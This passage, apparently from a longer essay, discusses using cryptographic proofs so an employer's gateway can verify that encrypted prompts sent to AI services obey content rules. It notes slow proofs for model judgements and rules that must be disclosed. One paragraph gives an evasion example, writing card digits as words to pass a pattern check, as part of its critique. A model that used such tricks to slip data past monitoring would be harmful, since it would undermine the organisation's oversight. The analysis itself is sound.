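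An employer could in principle use this to check an input restriction. An employee's computer would prove to the office gateway that her encrypted prompt contained no payment card number, and the gateway would let the prompt through without decrypting it. Unlike an anonymous survey or a sample without names, this would give the employer evidence about a particular person's prompts, though only those that pass through the gateway.

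The method works best with simple, precise rules. The employee's computer must have the rule to prove that she followed it, so a rule against mentioning any client would put the client list on every computer. An AI provider would likewise have to reveal its misuse rules to possible attackers.

Proofs about a language model's judgement are also very slow. *zkLLM*, published in 2024, could prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. That was a large advance, but an employee will not wait that long to send a prompt. Cross-request analysis would need a proof covering weeks of conversations.

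A proof or an attestation shows only that a stated check was run, not that the check is a good one. An employee could spell out the digits of a card number as words and still produce a valid proof that her prompt did not match the card pattern. Proofs would not correct the errors of a cleverer detector either. Suppose the firm in the earlier sampling example required a proof that its detector had passed each prompt. The 100 breaches a day that the detector misses would still go through with valid proofs. Employees who wrote the 1,990 innocent prompts that it wrongly flags could not produce a proof, and would have to reword their prompts or show them to someone.
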